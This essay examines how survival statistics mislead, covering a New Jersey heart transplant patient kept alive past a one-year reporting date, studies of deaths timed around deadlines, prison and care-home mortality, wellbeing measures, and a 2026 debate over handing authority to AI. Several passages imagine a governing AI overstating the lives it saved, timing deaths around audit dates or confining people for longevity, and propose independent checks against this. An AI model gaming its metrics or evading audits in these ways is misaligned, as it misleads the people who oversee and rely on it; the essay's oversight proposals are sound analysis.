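In a randomised trial of the AI itself, chance would decide whose doctors followed its advice. The two groups would have about the same mix of mild and severe illness, even in ways nobody had recorded. Every patient would count equally, and the investigators could compare actual deaths rather than predicted ones. If the AI really cut the death rate from 17 percent to 2 percent, a trial of about 110 patients would have a four in five chance of detecting it. Detecting a more believable fall from 20 percent to 15 percent just as reliably would take about 1,800 patients, fewer than the vasopressin trial has.

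A trial is meant to find out whether the AI's estimate is correct. An AI in authority might object that the comparison group would get worse treatment, but that objection assumes the estimate is correct.

A governing AI calculates how many lives it has saved by subtracting the deaths that occurred from the deaths its own model predicts would have occurred without it. Nobody can count the predicted deaths, so if the model exaggerates how many people would have died under human doctors, the AI takes credit for saving people who would have survived anyway, even if every entry in the death register is true. The people it governs could ask it to introduce a new treatment policy in half the country's districts, chosen at random, and let independent registrars count the deaths in both halves.

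## A New Jersey hospital: a patient kept alive for a survival statistic

Regulators judge American transplant programmes by whether patients are alive one year after the operation. The AI Clinician's developers similarly judged its treatments by whether patients were alive on a fixed date. In 2019 doctors at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey planned an unconscious man's care around the one-year date.

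### The seventh death

Darryl Young, a Navy veteran and former truck driver with heart failure, had a heart transplant at Newark Beth Israel on 21 September 2018. He suffered brain damage during the operation and never woke up. In October 2019 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published recordings of the transplant team's meetings. In an April 2019 meeting, the programme's director, Mark Zucker, said they needed to "keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum", because a national registry would issue its next report on survival rates then. He also told staff not to offer Young's family palliative care, which focuses on comfort, until September, a year after the transplant.

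Six of the 38 people who received hearts there in 2018 died within a year, a survival rate of 84.2 percent. The national rate for slightly earlier transplants was 91.5 percent. Young's death would have lowered the programme's rate to 81.6 percent. With so few patients, chance can change the rate noticeably. If a programme had 38 patients a year, each with the national 8.5 percent chance of dying, it would lose six or more in about one year in ten, and seven or more in about one year in 25.

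The team had reason to fear a low survival rate, even if it was partly due to bad luck. Medicare could audit a programme whose rate fell too far below what was expected, and could stop paying for its transplants. More than 20 programmes had lost Medicare funding in ten years, and most closed. Another 40 had signed improvement agreements, which Zucker said cost $2 million.

Zucker called the plan "very, very unethical" but practical, since a programme that shuts down saves nobody. The argument has some force, because the hospital had transplanted more than 1,000 hearts. But donor hearts are scarce, so if the programme had closed, other hospitals would probably have used most of the hearts it would have received. The plan depended on Young's family not asking to stop treatment, and the team avoided raising that option.

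Young's sister Andrea had the legal authority to decide for him. No doctor asked what care she wanted for him until late July, ten months after the operation. A few weeks later she was considering a do-not-resuscitate order but wasn't ready to have his ventilator removed, so she might have chosen much of the treatment he received. The doctors wronged both of them by keeping the choice from her, whatever she would have decided. Young was still alive on the anniversary and died three years later, on 12 September 2022.

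ProPublica found that the date had also affected the care of at least three other patients. According to Yosry Awad's medical record, he would stay in hospital until 27 May "to hit his one year anniversary", although staff said he had no medical need to be there. A surgeon recalled on one recording that a lung patient had stayed until day 366, left for rehabilitation and died that day.

### What the investigations found

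The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, inspected the hospital after the story appeared. ProPublica reported that in December 2019 CMS concluded the transplant programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", its most serious level of violation. The finding mainly concerned mistakes the hospital had identified but not corrected. Three heart patients, apparently including Young, suffered brain damage within seven months. After each of the first two cases, the hospital's own report recommended a review of its blood pressure monitoring equipment, but CMS found no evidence that anyone had done one. The low survival rate therefore probably reflected, in part, real failings in care, and keeping Young alive made it a weaker warning of them.

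In the case of a patient whose details match Young's, CMS also found no evidence that doctors had told the next of kin that his prognosis was poor. The children of another patient with brain damage told ProPublica that they had to press for a do-not-resuscitate order for more than a month.

The hospital disputed many of the findings and said its staff had kept Young's family informed. State officials lifted the "immediate jeopardy" label after the hospital changed some policies. According to ProPublica, lawyers hired by the hospital concluded that concern about survival rates had not affected Young's care after the transplant and that the care was not unethical. Their conclusions are hard to reconcile with recordings in which the director calls the plan unethical and gives the survival rate as the reason for it. Zucker left in 2020 after a year's leave, saying he was proud of the hospital's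 high-quality care. Walter notes in *Lawsuit accuses cardiologists, hospital of negligence after failed heart transplant* that CMS never accused Zucker of wrongdoing.

Andrea Young sued the hospital and several of its doctors for malpractice in 2024. According to ProPublica, she alleges that very low blood pressure during the operation caused the brain damage. The hospital would not discuss the case in detail while it was in court, and no ruling or settlement appears to be public.

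### Searching for deaths just after a deadline

If many hospitals kept patients alive to reach a cut-off, deaths would be unusually rare just before it and unusually common just after. The strongest sign comes from lung transplants. In *Impact of the lung allocation score on survival beyond 1 year*, Maxwell, Levitt and colleagues (2014) found that among patients who received lungs between 2005 and 2010, the risk of death rose by 44 percent in month 13 and 43 percent in month 14. Earlier groups showed no such rise. A ranking system introduced in 2005 gave lungs to older and sicker patients. That could explain worse survival in later years, but it doesn't easily explain a rise that starts right after the one-year mark.

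Deaths after liver transplants show no clear pattern around the one-year mark. *Mortality around the One-Year Survival Metric after Liver Transplantation* (Blebea, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) followed 67,245 recipients and found no significant fall in deaths in the five days before the anniversary. The risk of death was 25 percent higher in the two weeks after it, but this could have been chance, and over 30 days the difference almost vanished. Programmes at risk of a review because of poor results showed no jump in deaths. National data on heart recipients also show no jump in the two weeks after the anniversary.

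Many hospitals are also judged on deaths within 30 days of surgery. Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) examined 595,089 admissions for major heart surgery and found an abrupt rise in deaths around day 30, with no obvious medical cause. The rise could plausibly have started anywhere from day 20 to day 35, so it may have begun before the cut-off. In *Treat the patient or the data point?* (2014), Maxwell said the team had proved only that the pattern exists. He suggested that a doctor with a failing patient on day 25 might put off a talk about hospice care for a few days without malice, and perhaps without consciously thinking of the benchmark.

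Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019) looked for a similar rise in 1,725,291 surgical admissions at 158 hospitals. They compared deaths on days 26 to 30 with deaths on days 31 to 35 and found no significant rise at any hospital. The test was probably too strict to find one. Because it covered so many hospitals, it counted a result as significant only if chance would produce it less than 3 times in 10,000. If it compared five daily death rates with five others, as the description suggests, it would have found no significant rise even at a hospital where every later day was worse than every earlier day, because chance would produce a result that extreme about 8 times in 1,000. The survival curve for all the hospitals together is better evidence, and it shows no visible drop at day 30. Qiu and colleagues also cite a study of bypass surgery in Massachusetts and New York that found no rise after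 day 30.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that American hospitals routinely delay deaths past a deadline, though some doubt remains about lung transplants. They can't show that Newark was the only hospital to do it, because one death moved past the anniversary would be undetectable among the thousands of patients in a national study, even though it changes the survival rate of a 38-patient programme by 2.6 percentage points.

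A hospital judged only on deaths inside its walls can improve its figures by discharging dying patients. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a study by Baker and colleagues in which deaths in hospital fell for most conditions after hospitals' death rates became public, while deaths soon after discharge rose. For heart attacks, the death rate after discharge rose by 3.0 percentage points, according to *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, and total deaths within 30 days hardly changed. For heart failure, total deaths fell, so some of the improvement was real.

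### Turning away patients who might die

Hospitals can also protect a survival rate by refusing risky patients. Suppose a patient has a 70 percent chance of living for a year with a new heart and a 20 percent chance without one. The transplant would help this patient, but a programme with a 91.5 percent survival rate could expect its average to fall. Regulators try to prevent such refusals by comparing each programme's survival rate with the rate expected for patients as ill as its own. Doctors will still avoid risky patients if they think the adjustment is too small.

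The evidence of avoidance is clearest for heart attacks with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep the organs working. These patients are less likely to have a blocked artery opened in states that publish outcomes, according to *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support*. In 2006 New York began leaving the sickest of them out of its published results. Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* reports that the share who had the procedure then rose from 30.5 to 39.7 percent, while the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1 to 35.5 percent. The procedure also became more common and deaths less common in other states over the same years, so the policy change can explain only part of the improvement.

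Avoidance is less evident in bypass surgery. California's patients were as ill in 2006 as when public reporting began in 2003, and deaths in the highest-risk group fell by 26 percent, according to Medical Xpress' *Study finds public reporting of heart-bypass surgery outcomes in California* (2010). Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues (2019) found better survival in Massachusetts under mandatory reporting than in the country as a whole, and considered the evidence on avoidance inconclusive. Of the 22 studies of death rates in the systematic review, 12 found that public reporting reduced deaths and one found that it increased them. Abolishing survival measures because of cases like Young's could therefore lead to more deaths.

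Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* that the one-year measure still makes American heart transplant programmes too cautious. A successful transplant adds slightly to a programme's volume, while a failure can do disproportionate damage to its rating. They found that programmes accepted more hearts in May, just after an April reporting deadline, possibly because they had put off riskier operations until the next period. This is weak evidence of gaming, because the effect was small and the paper describes no similar rise after the other deadline, in October.

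They also found that about 20 percent of heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left the waiting list for some reason other than a transplant or death. Hospitals recorded more than a third of these patients as too sick and gave only "Other" as the reason for nearly another third. Removing a dying patient from the list can keep the death off a programme's record. Many of these patients were no doubt too ill for surgery, but the records don't show how many.

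### The measures that replaced one-year survival

Regulators had begun to relax the one-year test before Young's anniversary. Under a federal rule completed in September 2019, programmes no longer had to submit survival data to keep their Medicare funding, although the registry kept publishing the rates. The national organ network (OPTN), which can ask a programme to shut down, replaced its own one-year measure in 2021. *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (OPTN, 2021) sets out four new measures for adult patients, each with a threshold. The network reviews a programme if it is more likely than not to have crossed any of them.

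| Measure | Threshold, relative to the expected rate | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Organ failures or deaths in the first 90 days | above 1.75 | July 2022 |
| Organ failures or deaths from day 90 to one year | above 1.75 | July 2022 |
| Organ offers accepted | below 0.30 | July 2023 |
| Deaths before transplant | above 1.75 | July 2024 |

The third measure discourages programmes from refusing every risky organ. The fourth includes patients who die after a programme removes them from its list, so removal should no longer hide their deaths. The survival thresholds are also more lenient. Under the old rule, the network could review a programme that was 75 percent likely to have a failure rate only 1.2 times the expected one.

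The new measures would still have counted Young as a success, once on day 90 and again on day 365, because his heart was beating on both days. Splitting the year also gives a programme two dates to aim for. *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance metrics* notes that dividing the year into shorter periods may also make bad luck look like bad care, because deaths can fall close together by chance.

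Anagnostides and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring instead of twice-yearly reports, which would give programmes fewer deadlines to plan around. They also propose random audits of treatments that raise a patient's priority. Even with both changes, a measure of one-year survival would still depend on whether patients are alive at the anniversary.

### Scoring Young's year in QALYs

A QALY count would have given the team no reason to keep Young alive for the sake of its survival figures. The table compares the actual outcome with a hypothetical one in which he dies seven months after the operation. The quality weights are assumptions, because he couldn't describe his own state and people disagree about how to value permanent unconsciousness.

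| Measure of the first year | Dies after seven months | Alive at one year |
|---|---|---|
| One-year survival | failure | success |
| Years of life | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| QALYs at a weight of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QALYs at a weight of −0.2 | −0.12 | −0.20 |

At a quality weight of 0, the five months between the April meeting and the anniversary add no QALYs. At $3,000 a day, which ProPublica gives as a typical cost of intensive care, those months cost about $450,000. A planner maximising QALYs would have spent that money on someone else.

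But if the weight is negative, the QALY total rises if he dies sooner. A hospital judged on that total would have had a motive to steer Andrea Young towards ending treatment, perhaps by not telling her it could continue. She was not ready to make that decision in August, and neither measure records whether anyone let her make it. A hospital could also leave him out of the QALY count by surveying only patients who could answer a questionnaire.

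### Who could have found out

An auditor would have found the survival rate correct, because Young was alive on 21 September 2019. By contrast, a Cuban doctor who records an infant's death as a stillbirth creates a false record that someone could in principle disprove. The survival rate misled people because they took survival as a sign of good care, while the team was keeping Young alive partly to raise the rate.

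The hospital's files contained some evidence. Awad's chart stated the reason for his longer stay, and CMS found that Young's had no record of the conversations his doctors should have had with his family. But CMS investigated only after eight current and former employees had spoken to ProPublica. The hospital had a hotline and an ethics team for such concerns, but neither had received a complaint about a transplant patient. CMS also found that staff had violated patients' rights by giving their information to a journalist. Andrea Young's lawsuit makes the same claim, although she had earlier thanked the people who came forward.

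A governing AI that ran the hospitals itself might employ nobody who could make a recording. The people it governed could send inspectors outside its control to ask randomly chosen families what options they had heard about, and when. They could also judge survival on a different, secret date for each patient. The AI could not then time deaths around a known date, but it would have a reason to keep patients like Young alive until the last possible date.

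## Prisons and closed care homes: survival secured by confinement

Throughout the period from 1985 to 1998, working-age Black men in American state prisons had lower death rates than Black men of the same age outside, according to Patterson's *Incarcerating death* (2010). White male prisoners had higher rates than white men outside. Black men outside prison died at much higher rates than white men outside, but among prisoners the difference almost disappeared.

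David Rosen and colleagues found a similar pattern in North Carolina. They matched prison records with state health records for men aged 20 to 79 who were in prison at some point between 1995 and 2005. *Black men survive longer in prison than out* (Pittman, 2011) reports that Black prisoners were half as likely to die as Black men of the same age outside, while white prisoners were about 12 percent more likely to die than white men outside.

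*State-level variation in the imprisonment-mortality relationship, 2001−2010* (Wildeman, Noonan and colleagues, 2016) covers men aged 18 to 54 in nine states. The table gives yearly deaths per 100,000 men in four of those states, adjusted for age.

| State | Black men in prison | Black men outside | White men in prison | White men outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 139 | 451 | 180 | 250 |
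| Georgia | 159 | 428 | 197 | 291 |
| New York | 186 | 405 | 185 | 214 |
| South Carolina | 198 | 514 | 300 | 322 |

The death rate of Black prisoners ranged from 16 percent of the outside rate in Washington state to 46 percent in New York. A Black man in a California prison was less likely to die in a given year than a white man outside.

### Why fewer men died inside

Prisoners don't drive, and they have less access to guns and drugs. Spaulding, Seals and colleagues (2011), in *Prisoner survival inside and outside of the institution*, followed 23,510 people who were in prison in Georgia on 30 June 1991. While they remained in prison, their death rate was 85 percent of what their age, sex and race would predict, and for Black men it was 66 percent. Fewer killings, road deaths, accidental poisonings and suicides accounted for about three quarters of the overall reduction.

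Safety from violence and accidents explains only part of why Black prisoners had a lower death rate than other Black men. When Patterson removed gun and road deaths from the figures for people outside prison, some of the difference remained. In North Carolina, Black prisoners were also 30 to 40 percent less likely than other Black men to die of cancer or heart disease.

Medical care is the most likely explanation for the rest, because even poor prison care can be better than what many of these men had before. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that prisons may not deliberately ignore a prisoner's serious medical needs, but poor Americans outside prison have no general right to treatment. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics found that, among prisoners who died of illness between 2001 and 2004, medical staff had assessed over 90 percent for the illness that killed them.

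### Healthy arrivals and dying men sent home

Wildeman and colleagues cite a 2015 test that makes it highly unlikely that the death rates are low because courts tend to imprison healthier men. Such selection could make the rates misleading, since someone with advanced heart failure is not likely to commit a robbery, but about half of male prisoners report a chronic medical condition.

Early release of dying prisoners is a more serious problem. Suppose 30 of a state's 10,000 prisoners would die this year, but the prisons send 8 of them home for their last weeks. The prison death rate falls by 27 percent, although nobody lives longer. When Spaulding and colleagues adjusted for such releases in Georgia, the protective effect of prison disappeared.

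Releases of dying men would have to be far more common to explain the largest differences. If Black men in California had the same death rate in prison as outside, the prisons would have had to send home more than two dying men for every one who died in custody.

The results for white men conflict less than they seem to. In North Carolina, white prisoners had higher death rates only from age 50, and the nine-state study, which found lower rates for white prisoners, stopped at 54. White men also have less to gain from prison because fewer of them die young outside. The same may be true of women, whose death rates in prison were often close to those outside. The ratio of death rates inside prison to those outside therefore depends heavily on how dangerous life is outside. Prison does not reduce deaths everywhere. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality during and following incarceration in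 Brazil* (the Brazilian study) found that men in closed prisons died at 1.3 times the outside rate overall and at seven times the outside rate from tuberculosis.

### Deaths after release

Former prisoners die at high rates. Clarke's *Census Bureau Report Finds Risk of Death Nearly Triples for Prisoners* describes a study of Americans released in 2010, who were 2.8 times as likely to die as similar people in the general population. If imprisonment causes the extra deaths, they may offset the lives saved while people are in prison.

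*The Dose–Response of Time Served in Prison on Mortality* (Patterson, 2013) followed 111,509 people released on parole in New York. Each extra year in prison raised the odds of dying on parole by 15.6 percent, which Patterson translated into a loss of two years of life for every year served.

The two-year figure is calculated as if the death rate stayed higher for the rest of a person's life. That is hard to reconcile with Patterson's finding that the extra risk wears off over a period about two thirds as long as the time served, or eight months for a one-year sentence. About 0.9 percent of the parolees died per year of parole. If a one-year sentence raised that risk by 15.6 percent for eight months, a man with 43 years left to live would lose about two weeks.

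People who serve longer sentences may also have led riskier lives. Patterson adjusted for the type of crime, but only in broad categories. Two Swedish reforms offer a better test because they raised the share of a sentence that prisoners had to serve from one half to two thirds without changing the sentences themselves. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist, in *The Health Effects of Prison*, found that the extra time did not harm prisoners' health after release and that their overall risk of death fell.

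*The Effect of Incarceration on Mortality* (Norris, Pecenco and Weaver, 2024) found a similar result in Ohio. Defendants' risk of death halved while they were in prison and did not increase after release, so imprisonment lengthened their lives overall. On this evidence, former prisoners die early mainly because they return to the dangers they faced before.

It is still unclear whether imprisonment itself shortens lives. Bovell-Ammon, Xuan and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Incarceration With Mortality by Race*, followed 7,974 Americans for up to 39 years. Black participants who had been imprisoned had a 65 percent higher death rate than those who had not, but other participants showed no such difference. This study is weaker evidence about causes than the Swedish one, because people who go to prison differ from those who don't in ways that are hard to measure. Harsh conditions may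 do lasting harm even if prison in general does not. In North Carolina, people who had spent more than 14 days in solitary confinement had a 34 percent higher death rate after release, according to *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release*.

### Seven weeks of life for a year in prison

If the whole difference in California is due to prison, a year inside reduces a Black man's chance of dying that year from 0.451 to 0.139 percent. If he could otherwise expect to live another 45 years, he gains 0.00312 × 45 = 0.14 years, or about seven weeks.

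He spends 52 weeks in prison to get them. If a year in prison is worth less than 86 percent of a year outside, he loses more than he gains. Life expectancy counts the two years equally, so it would record only the gain. Few free men would accept the exchange. Norris and colleagues sensibly conclude that governments should reduce the dangers outside prison.

### Prison deaths since 2019

Even the gain in survival may have shrunk. Carson (2021), in *Mortality in State and Federal Prisons, 2001–2019*, reports 308 deaths per 100,000 state prisoners in 2019, compared with 435 among American adults after adjusting for age, sex and race. Prisoners were half as likely to die of drugs or alcohol. But killings in state prisons rose from 39 in 2001 to 143 in 2019, and prisoners were almost three times as likely as other adults to die by homicide. The homicide comparison covers all prisoners and could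 differ for young Black men, who face much more violence outside prison than most Americans do.

During the pandemic, people in prison died at 3.4 times the rate of the free population, according to the criminal justice newsroom The Marshall Project. *Exclusive-State prisons grew deadlier and more violent amid guard shortage, review finds* (Heath, 2026) describes a review in which the death rate in 12 state prison systems rose by 47 percent between 2019 and 2024. The same increase nationwide would have raised the 2019 rate of 308 to about 453, above that year's rate outside prison. The review attributed the rise partly to a shortage of guards but could not prove it.

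The counts have also become less reliable. *Death and disappearance* (Sykes, Chavez and Strong, 2025) cites a Senate inquiry that found at least 341 state prison deaths missing from federal records in 2021. That equals about 9 percent of the deaths in 2019, too few to explain the whole difference between prisoners and other adults in that year. But counts differ even for single states. For Alabama in 2024, the review that Heath describes counted 337 deaths, and Alabama Appleseed, a campaign group, counted 277.

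### Care homes closed against Covid-19

Prisons confine people to punish them or to protect others, but in March 2020 care homes in many countries confined residents for their own protection. On 13 March, the United States told nursing homes to stop nearly all visits, and the Netherlands imposed a national ban a week later.

The case for closing care homes to visitors was strong. By 18 March 2020, investigators had linked 167 Covid-19 infections to one nursing home near Seattle: 101 residents, 50 staff and 16 visitors. About a third of the infected residents died. Tests were scarce, people without symptoms could pass on the virus, and there was no vaccine, so waiting for better evidence might have led to more deaths.

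Nobody has a good estimate of how many deaths the visiting bans prevented. Nearly all homes in a country closed at about the same time, so there were few open homes to compare them with, and most homes also introduced masks, testing and isolation of the sick. Lee-Fay Low and colleagues reviewed the research in January 2021 and found no scientific evidence that visitors had brought the virus into care homes. That is weak evidence that visits were safe, because most homes had allowed no visitors when infections were at their peak. Even under a ban, staff came and went every day and could still bring the virus in. A large study of English care homes found fewer infections where staff received sick pay and where managers relied less on agency workers.

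### The Dutch trial reopening

To test a way of lifting the ban, the Dutch government allowed 26 nursing homes across the country to let visitors back in from 11 May 2020. *Involve Residents to Ensure Person-Centered Nursing Home Care During Crises* reports that each resident could at first have one named visitor, who had to make an appointment and pass a health check. Some homes limited visits to between 30 and 60 minutes, while others set no limit. Families were relieved, particularly those of residents with dementia or poor hearing, for whom video calls had worked badly, but masks made the visits somewhat impersonal.

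Hilde Verbeek and colleagues, who monitored the trial, reported that the homes had no new infections in its first weeks. This was encouraging, but the trial included only 26 homes. Even if visits had given each home a one in nine chance of an outbreak, the trial would still have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Infections were also falling in the Netherlands at the time. Another 50 homes could reopen on 25 May, according to *After COVID-19 vaccinations*.

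For *The Impact of Visitation Guidelines During COVID-19 on Well-Being and Daily Life* (2021), Gerritsen, Backhaus and colleagues surveyed the 76 homes three times up to March 2021. They found that the visitor ban had harmed residents' well-being and concluded that a general ban was unnecessary and might do more harm than good. A staff member completed the questionnaires for each home, so the answers describe how residents seemed to staff.

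*The impact of protective measures against COVID-19 on the wellbeing of residents* reviews interviews with residents from the first wave. Residents in Israel said that their mental health had deteriorated and that they had lost control over their lives, although most understood the reasons for the rules. In another set of interviews, residents described a loss of self-determination, which the lack of company made worse.

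Residents also declined physically. In Connecticut, Michael Levere and colleagues found that unplanned weight loss became about two and a half times as common in nursing homes after the pandemic began. Residents who never caught Covid lost weight too. The ban can't explain all of this, since residents were also afraid, ate alone in their rooms and had fewer staff to help them.

By the summer of 2020, homes had more tests and protective equipment, and the Dutch trial had shown a way to allow supervised visits. The case for keeping every visitor out was much weaker than in March, although the guardians' motives were just as good.

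### What the standard questionnaire asks

QALYs may not capture what residents and prisoners lose, because the quality weights depend on the questions behind them. The EQ-5D-5L covers only a person's health today, in terms of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A healthy, well-treated prisoner could truthfully report no problems in any of these areas. Despite his confinement, his quality weight would be 1, above the average English adult's 0.891.

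A confined person whose health would allow a family visit may report no problem with "usual activities", even though the questionnaire's examples of these are work, study, housework, family and leisure.

A hypothetical care home resident has moderate pain and moderate problems with walking, washing and usual activities, but is not anxious or depressed. An English value set published in 2018 gives her a weight of 0.697. If the ban leaves her moderately anxious or depressed, her weight falls by 0.104 to 0.593. If she bears her isolation calmly, it does not fall, because the loss of company and freedom counts only if it makes her distressed or physically worse.

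### Measures that ask about company and control

Some health economists have responded with capability scales, which measure what people are able to do and be. The approach comes from Amartya Sen, who argued that a good life depends on real opportunities as well as contentment. Joanna Coast and colleagues in Britain used it to develop the ICECAP questionnaires. The version for older people, ICECAP-O, has five headings with four levels each, and scores run from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability).

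The table applies Coast's British values, rounded to two decimal places, to the same resident. Her answers are invented.

| Heading | Before the ban | Score | During the ban | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love and friendship | can have a lot | 0.23 | can have a little | 0.13 |
| Thinking about the future | a little concern | 0.11 | a little concern | 0.11 |
| Things that make her feel valued | can do a few | 0.13 | can do none | 0.02 |
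| Enjoyment and pleasure | can have a lot | 0.16 | can have a little | 0.12 |
| Independence | in a few things | 0.11 | in nothing | −0.05 |
| Total | | 0.74 | | 0.33 |

Her ICECAP-O score falls by 0.41, about four times as much as her EQ-5D weight does, partly because ICECAP-O has separate headings for company and independence.

Another proposal is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. In 2021, the British Treasury accepted it for judging public spending. If the resident's satisfaction falls from 7 to 4 during a year of isolation, she loses 3 WELLBYs. The life satisfaction question isn't limited to health, so anything that matters to her can affect her answer.

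Whether a ban appears to do more good than harm can depend on the measure used. Suppose a home has 100 residents like her, and a three-month ban prevents five deaths. Each person saved lives two more years in the condition they were in before the ban. The residents spend a combined 25 years in isolation. The table treats 0 on every scale as equivalent to being dead, which is disputable, especially for life satisfaction.

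| Measure | Gain from five lives saved | Loss from isolation | Net result | Deaths a ban must prevent to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 10 | 0 | +10 | 1 |
| QALYs from EQ-5D | 7.0 | 2.6 | +4.4 | 2 |
| Years of full capability (ICECAP-O) | 7.4 | 10.3 | −2.9 | 7 |
| WELLBYs | 70 | 75 | −5 | 6 |

In a home where the virus would have killed 20 residents and a ban would have saved half of them, the ban would have come out ahead on every measure. Officials feared something close to this in March 2020. If the ban had prevented only three or four deaths, it would have come out ahead on some measures and behind on others. The QALY result also depends on how badly residents took their isolation. If all of them had become severely anxious or depressed, the loss would have been 7.1 QALYs, about as much as the ban would have gained.

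One compromise is to add some of the missing questions to a health questionnaire. The organisation behind EQ-5D has developed one called EQ-HWB, which also covers loneliness and control over daily life. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give company relative to freedom from pain.

### Losses that the broader measures miss

The resident's answers could improve while visits are still banned. ICECAP-O measures whether she can have the love and friendship she *wants*. If after a year she has stopped wanting visits, she may truthfully say that she has all she wants, and her score on that item would rise from 0.13 to 0.25, higher than before the ban. Her life satisfaction could recover in the same way. As with adaptation to disability, we can't tell from her answers whether she has found new pleasures or given up on the old ones.

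The measures also don't show who decided that a resident should be isolated. One resident may ask to stay in her room until the danger passes, while another wants her daughter to visit and accepts the risk. Under a general ban on visits, both could give the same answer about independence, though only the second was denied her choice. Any measure that averages their scores also hides this difference.

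Residents' scores don't include their relatives' losses. *Psychosocial Impact of COVID-19 Nursing Home Restrictions on Visitors of Residents*, an Irish survey, found that many visitors had low emotional well-being under the restrictions, particularly when the resident had dementia or a similar impairment.

Some of the people most affected, such as residents with advanced dementia, need someone else to complete the questionnaire, and that person may work for the home. Prisoners may doubt that their answers will stay private.

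A governing AI that confined its people for their own safety could produce long lives and, after a generation, high satisfaction scores, because people who had grown up indoors might not miss what they had never had. The scores would be more convincing if anyone could leave for a year, with money and somewhere to live, and return if they wished. If most of those who left came back, that would be some evidence that the AI was giving them a life they wanted. But if leaving meant losing their medical care, they might have come back only because they were ill.

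## The promise of much longer lives as a reason to give an AI authority

Some people in the AI industry reportedly think that an AI could earn authority by lengthening people's lives, and that people would then be wrong to withhold it. Prison governors and care home managers, by contrast, already had authority over the people whose lives they lengthened.

### The dispute of November 2026

Axios, an American news site, reported the argument on 25 November 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, its proponents think people should give up control once an AI has clearly proved better than humans at curing diseases and averting disasters. They think keeping control after that would be irrational, and perhaps wrong. They compare this with driving, arguing that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

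Mills attributed this thinking to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and to others. People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions told Axios that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent AIs, which would be far more capable than people.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying people should not give up governing themselves even if a central authority would decide more efficiently. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling government by AI "a terrible idea". He is more favourable to letting AI complete single tasks,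 such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. A follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quotes him saying this "will save a lot of lives".

People disagree about whether the denial is accurate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Amodei had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and his reply did not address that remark. The remark is compatible with either view, since a life-critical case could be a car's brakes or a country's health budget. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI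 handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering to cure cancer in exchange for people losing all control over their future is "a terrible sales pitch". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, goes further by supporting limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

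The blogger Scott Alexander openly defends handing authority over to an AI. Teslo (2026) quotes him in *Handing over humanity* as willing to let a godlike AI arrange the world as it sees fit, provided people are first satisfied that it is fully aligned, meaning that it wants what is good for them. Others expect a handover without welcoming it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who rejects the idea, told a Harvard audience that the industry's "silent consensus" rests on a shared feeling that a handover is inevitable (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

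### The argument in five steps

The version in the news reports leaves out some steps that it needs. A fuller version might run:

1. AI will prevent disease and disaster better than people can, and the results will show it.
2. When an AI does a life-saving task better than people, people should let it do that task.
3. An AI that is best at saving lives will also be best at governing.
4. An AI that has saved so many lives wishes people well and will go on doing so.
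5. People should therefore give the AI authority over them, and refusing would cost lives for no good reason.

Amodei says he accepts the first two claims but rejects the conclusion. This is consistent, because the first two support letting AI design drugs and drive cars, and only the third and fourth support letting it rule.

### How far lives could lengthen

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes several predictions about medicine, all of which he calls guesswork. Powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Cancer deaths might fall by 95 percent or more, and the human lifespan might double to 150. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. People who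 reach 150 might then gain years faster than they use them up and live as long as they want, though he adds that this may be biologically impossible.

The twentieth-century trend is weak evidence that life expectancy will double again, because much of the first doubling came from saving children, each of whom gained a whole adult life. Few children now die in rich countries. In the invented life table for the AI's later year, life expectancy is 81.0 years, and it would rise only to 84.0 if nobody died before 60.

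The remaining gains must come mostly from old age, and they are hard to achieve. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving the death rate at every age gives each person the risk of someone eight years younger and adds about eight years to life expectancy. Going from 86, about the level for women in the longest-lived countries, to 150 would take eight halvings, which would reduce the death rate at every age to 1/256 of its current level. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues estimated in 1990 that even eliminating all cancer would add only about three years, because the people saved would soon die of something else.

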